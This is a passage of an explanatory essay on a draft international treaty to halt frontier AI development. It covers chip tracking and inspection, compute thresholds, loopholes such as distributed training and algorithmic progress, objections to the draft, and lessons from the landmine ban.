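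To enforce the limit, the coalition would first have to find the chips. Governments would require owners to report them, and would also check sales records, look for unusual electricity use and send inspectors to suspicious sites. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored data centre. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

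If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the upper limit but only about a week to pass the lower one. A small laboratory could therefore break the approval rule without much risk of discovery, though it would struggle to build anything near the frontier.

Inside the monitored data centres, inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or running old ones. At first they would need continuing physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking, which would require fewer visits and expose fewer commercial or military secrets. Barnett suggests that if neither side trusted these methods, each could disconnect its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, though people would lose the AI services they already use.

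Because algorithms keep improving, the draft also bans some research, including work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Other governments might also notice if several leading researchers disappeared into a secret programme.

Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. They might also face sanctions. As a last resort, members could disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement needs this worldwide reach because a pact between the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

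### How governments could lose the option

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, argues in *The Closing Window* that if governments wait until the danger is obvious, as some officials might prefer, they might no longer be able to impose one. He describes fifteen ways this could happen and judges that five would be almost impossible to reverse, six would be difficult to reverse and four would be reversible.

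Several problems with such an agreement concern the chips. The more chips there are, and the more widely companies and smugglers spread them, the harder they are to find. Governments that expect a ban might hoard chips beforehand. Governments might also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, which could make an honest country appear to be cheating.

Distributed training and better algorithms also make the limit on training less effective. In distributed training, a developer links many small groups of chips over the internet. A hundred groups of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million. If the developer could link them without losing any speed, together they would reach the draft's upper limit in about a week, instead of the two years one group would need. Better algorithms are a bigger worry. At the rates of improvement Barnett cites, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train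 today could be trained within a limit of 10^24 a little over four years from now at the slowest rate, or less than 14 months from now at the fastest. The ban on research is supposed to prevent this, but it would do little if AI systems were already doing the research.

The worst case is that a company trains a catastrophically dangerous model before any agreement exists. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could order the company to delete such a model but could not prove to a rival that no copies remained. Inspectors would then have to monitor the large groups of chips that can train a model and also the much smaller groups that can run one.

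Politics can also end the opportunity for an agreement. People and businesses may come to depend on AI so much that they will not accept limits, and AI companies may gain more influence over governments. Barnett thinks the companies' influence could be reversed but that dependence on AI would be hard to undo.

He does not give a date for the point of no return, and he thinks it may arrive without anyone recognising it. Nor does he estimate how likely each of his fifteen possible mechanisms is. But his argument supports tracking chips now, even for people who doubt a halt will ever be necessary, because tracking is a small burden compared with a halt and would take years to set up if work began only in a crisis.

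### Objections to the draft

The most obvious objection is that the United States would have to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the AI draft's disadvantages. The Baruch Plan failed partly because it would have preserved an American lead. The AI draft would be easier for China to accept, since Chinese companies are behind, but harder for the United States. An American president would have to believe that safety from a disaster was worth more than the lead.

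Verification is the next difficulty. Inspectors cannot prove that a country as large as China has no hidden chips. Supporters can answer that inspectors only need to find projects big enough to matter, which require thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and well-known scientists. Because the gap between the two countries is about six months, inspectors would also have to discover a breach within months for the other side to respond in time. This seems possible today but will become harder as algorithms improve.

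Governments could also abuse the power to enforce the treaty. Yann LeCun's fear of central control applies especially to a council of two governments, one of them a dictatorship, that decides what research is allowed. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule but think the race creates more. They can point out that the treaty would leave ordinary users and small groups of chips alone. That is a good defence of the limits on chips but a weaker defence of the limits on research, which could grow to cover more and more of computer science. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, so negotiators could not just drop them.

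Finally, the limits could be a mistake. Suppose that better AI would save a million lives a year through new medicines. A twenty-year halt would then lead to 20 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If the halt removed a 10 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, it would save 800 million lives on average. Removing a 0.25 per cent chance would save 20 million, which would equal the lives lost. But the calculation assumes that the halt works, that researchers use the time to make AI safe, and that the risk is not close to zero. People who doubt any of these assumptions may reject the treaty.

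The draft lets the parties change the thresholds, which would limit the damage from a mistake. But governments can get used to having a power, and two countries that had shut out all their competitors might be slow to let them back in. It would be safer to let an independent scientific panel judge when the evidence justified looser limits.

### Leaving the great powers behind

If Washington and Beijing will not agree, others could try to act without them, as the campaign against anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and a group of American Vietnam War veterans, launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Their evidence was easy to understand, because mines went on maiming farmers and children long after wars ended.

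Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same consensus forum where Leo XIV hopes for a ban on autonomous weapons. In May 1996 they agreed only to restrict mines. That October, Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted to go further. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended it by inviting the other delegations, to their surprise, to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

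Austria wrote the first draft of the landmine treaty, and Norway hosted the final negotiations, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so a single government could no longer block the treaty. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and stayed out when the others refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

The treaty achieved a good deal without them. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapon almost disappeared. The stigma also influenced some non-members. American forces, for example, used almost no anti-personnel mines between the Gulf War of 1991 and the end of 2024. The treaty has no permanent inspectorate, but since 1999 the campaigners have published a yearly report naming the countries that lay mines.

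Stigma had little effect on a government that thought it needed mines to win a war. Russia has laid them in Ukraine on a huge scale since 2022. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty banning them. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. It requires only six months' notice, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced it was suspending its membership. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

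The five countries kept the ban for years while they felt reasonably safe, and left when a hostile neighbour that had never joined was using the weapon. A country that gave up advanced AI while its main rival kept going would face similar pressure. It could also reverse its decision quickly, since the chips would still be in its data centres.

### What smaller states could do about AI

A landmine treaty saves lives even if the great powers ignore it, because each field without mines is safer. But an AI treaty among countries that build no frontier models would not slow the race. Those countries could still make some practices shameful, such as letting AI systems improve themselves without human approval, and refuse to buy from companies that engage in them.

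A few smaller states have more direct power because they control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they need. If the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments agreed to allow sales only to buyers who accepted chip tracking, they could build part of the system that Scher and colleagues describe before the United States and China signed an agreement.

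They would find it hard to defy both powers at once. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. But they have some independence. The Egyptian news site Elbalad reports that on a trip to Beijing in 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China and insisted that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls. He and his Chinese counterpart also called for international rules on military AI. The Dutch government was resisting controls in this case, so it would have to want restraint before it could use its position to promote it.

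Campaigners could also do some of the checking, as they have with landmines. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to track the construction of large data centres. This can show that a company or country is adding computing power, but not what the computers are doing.
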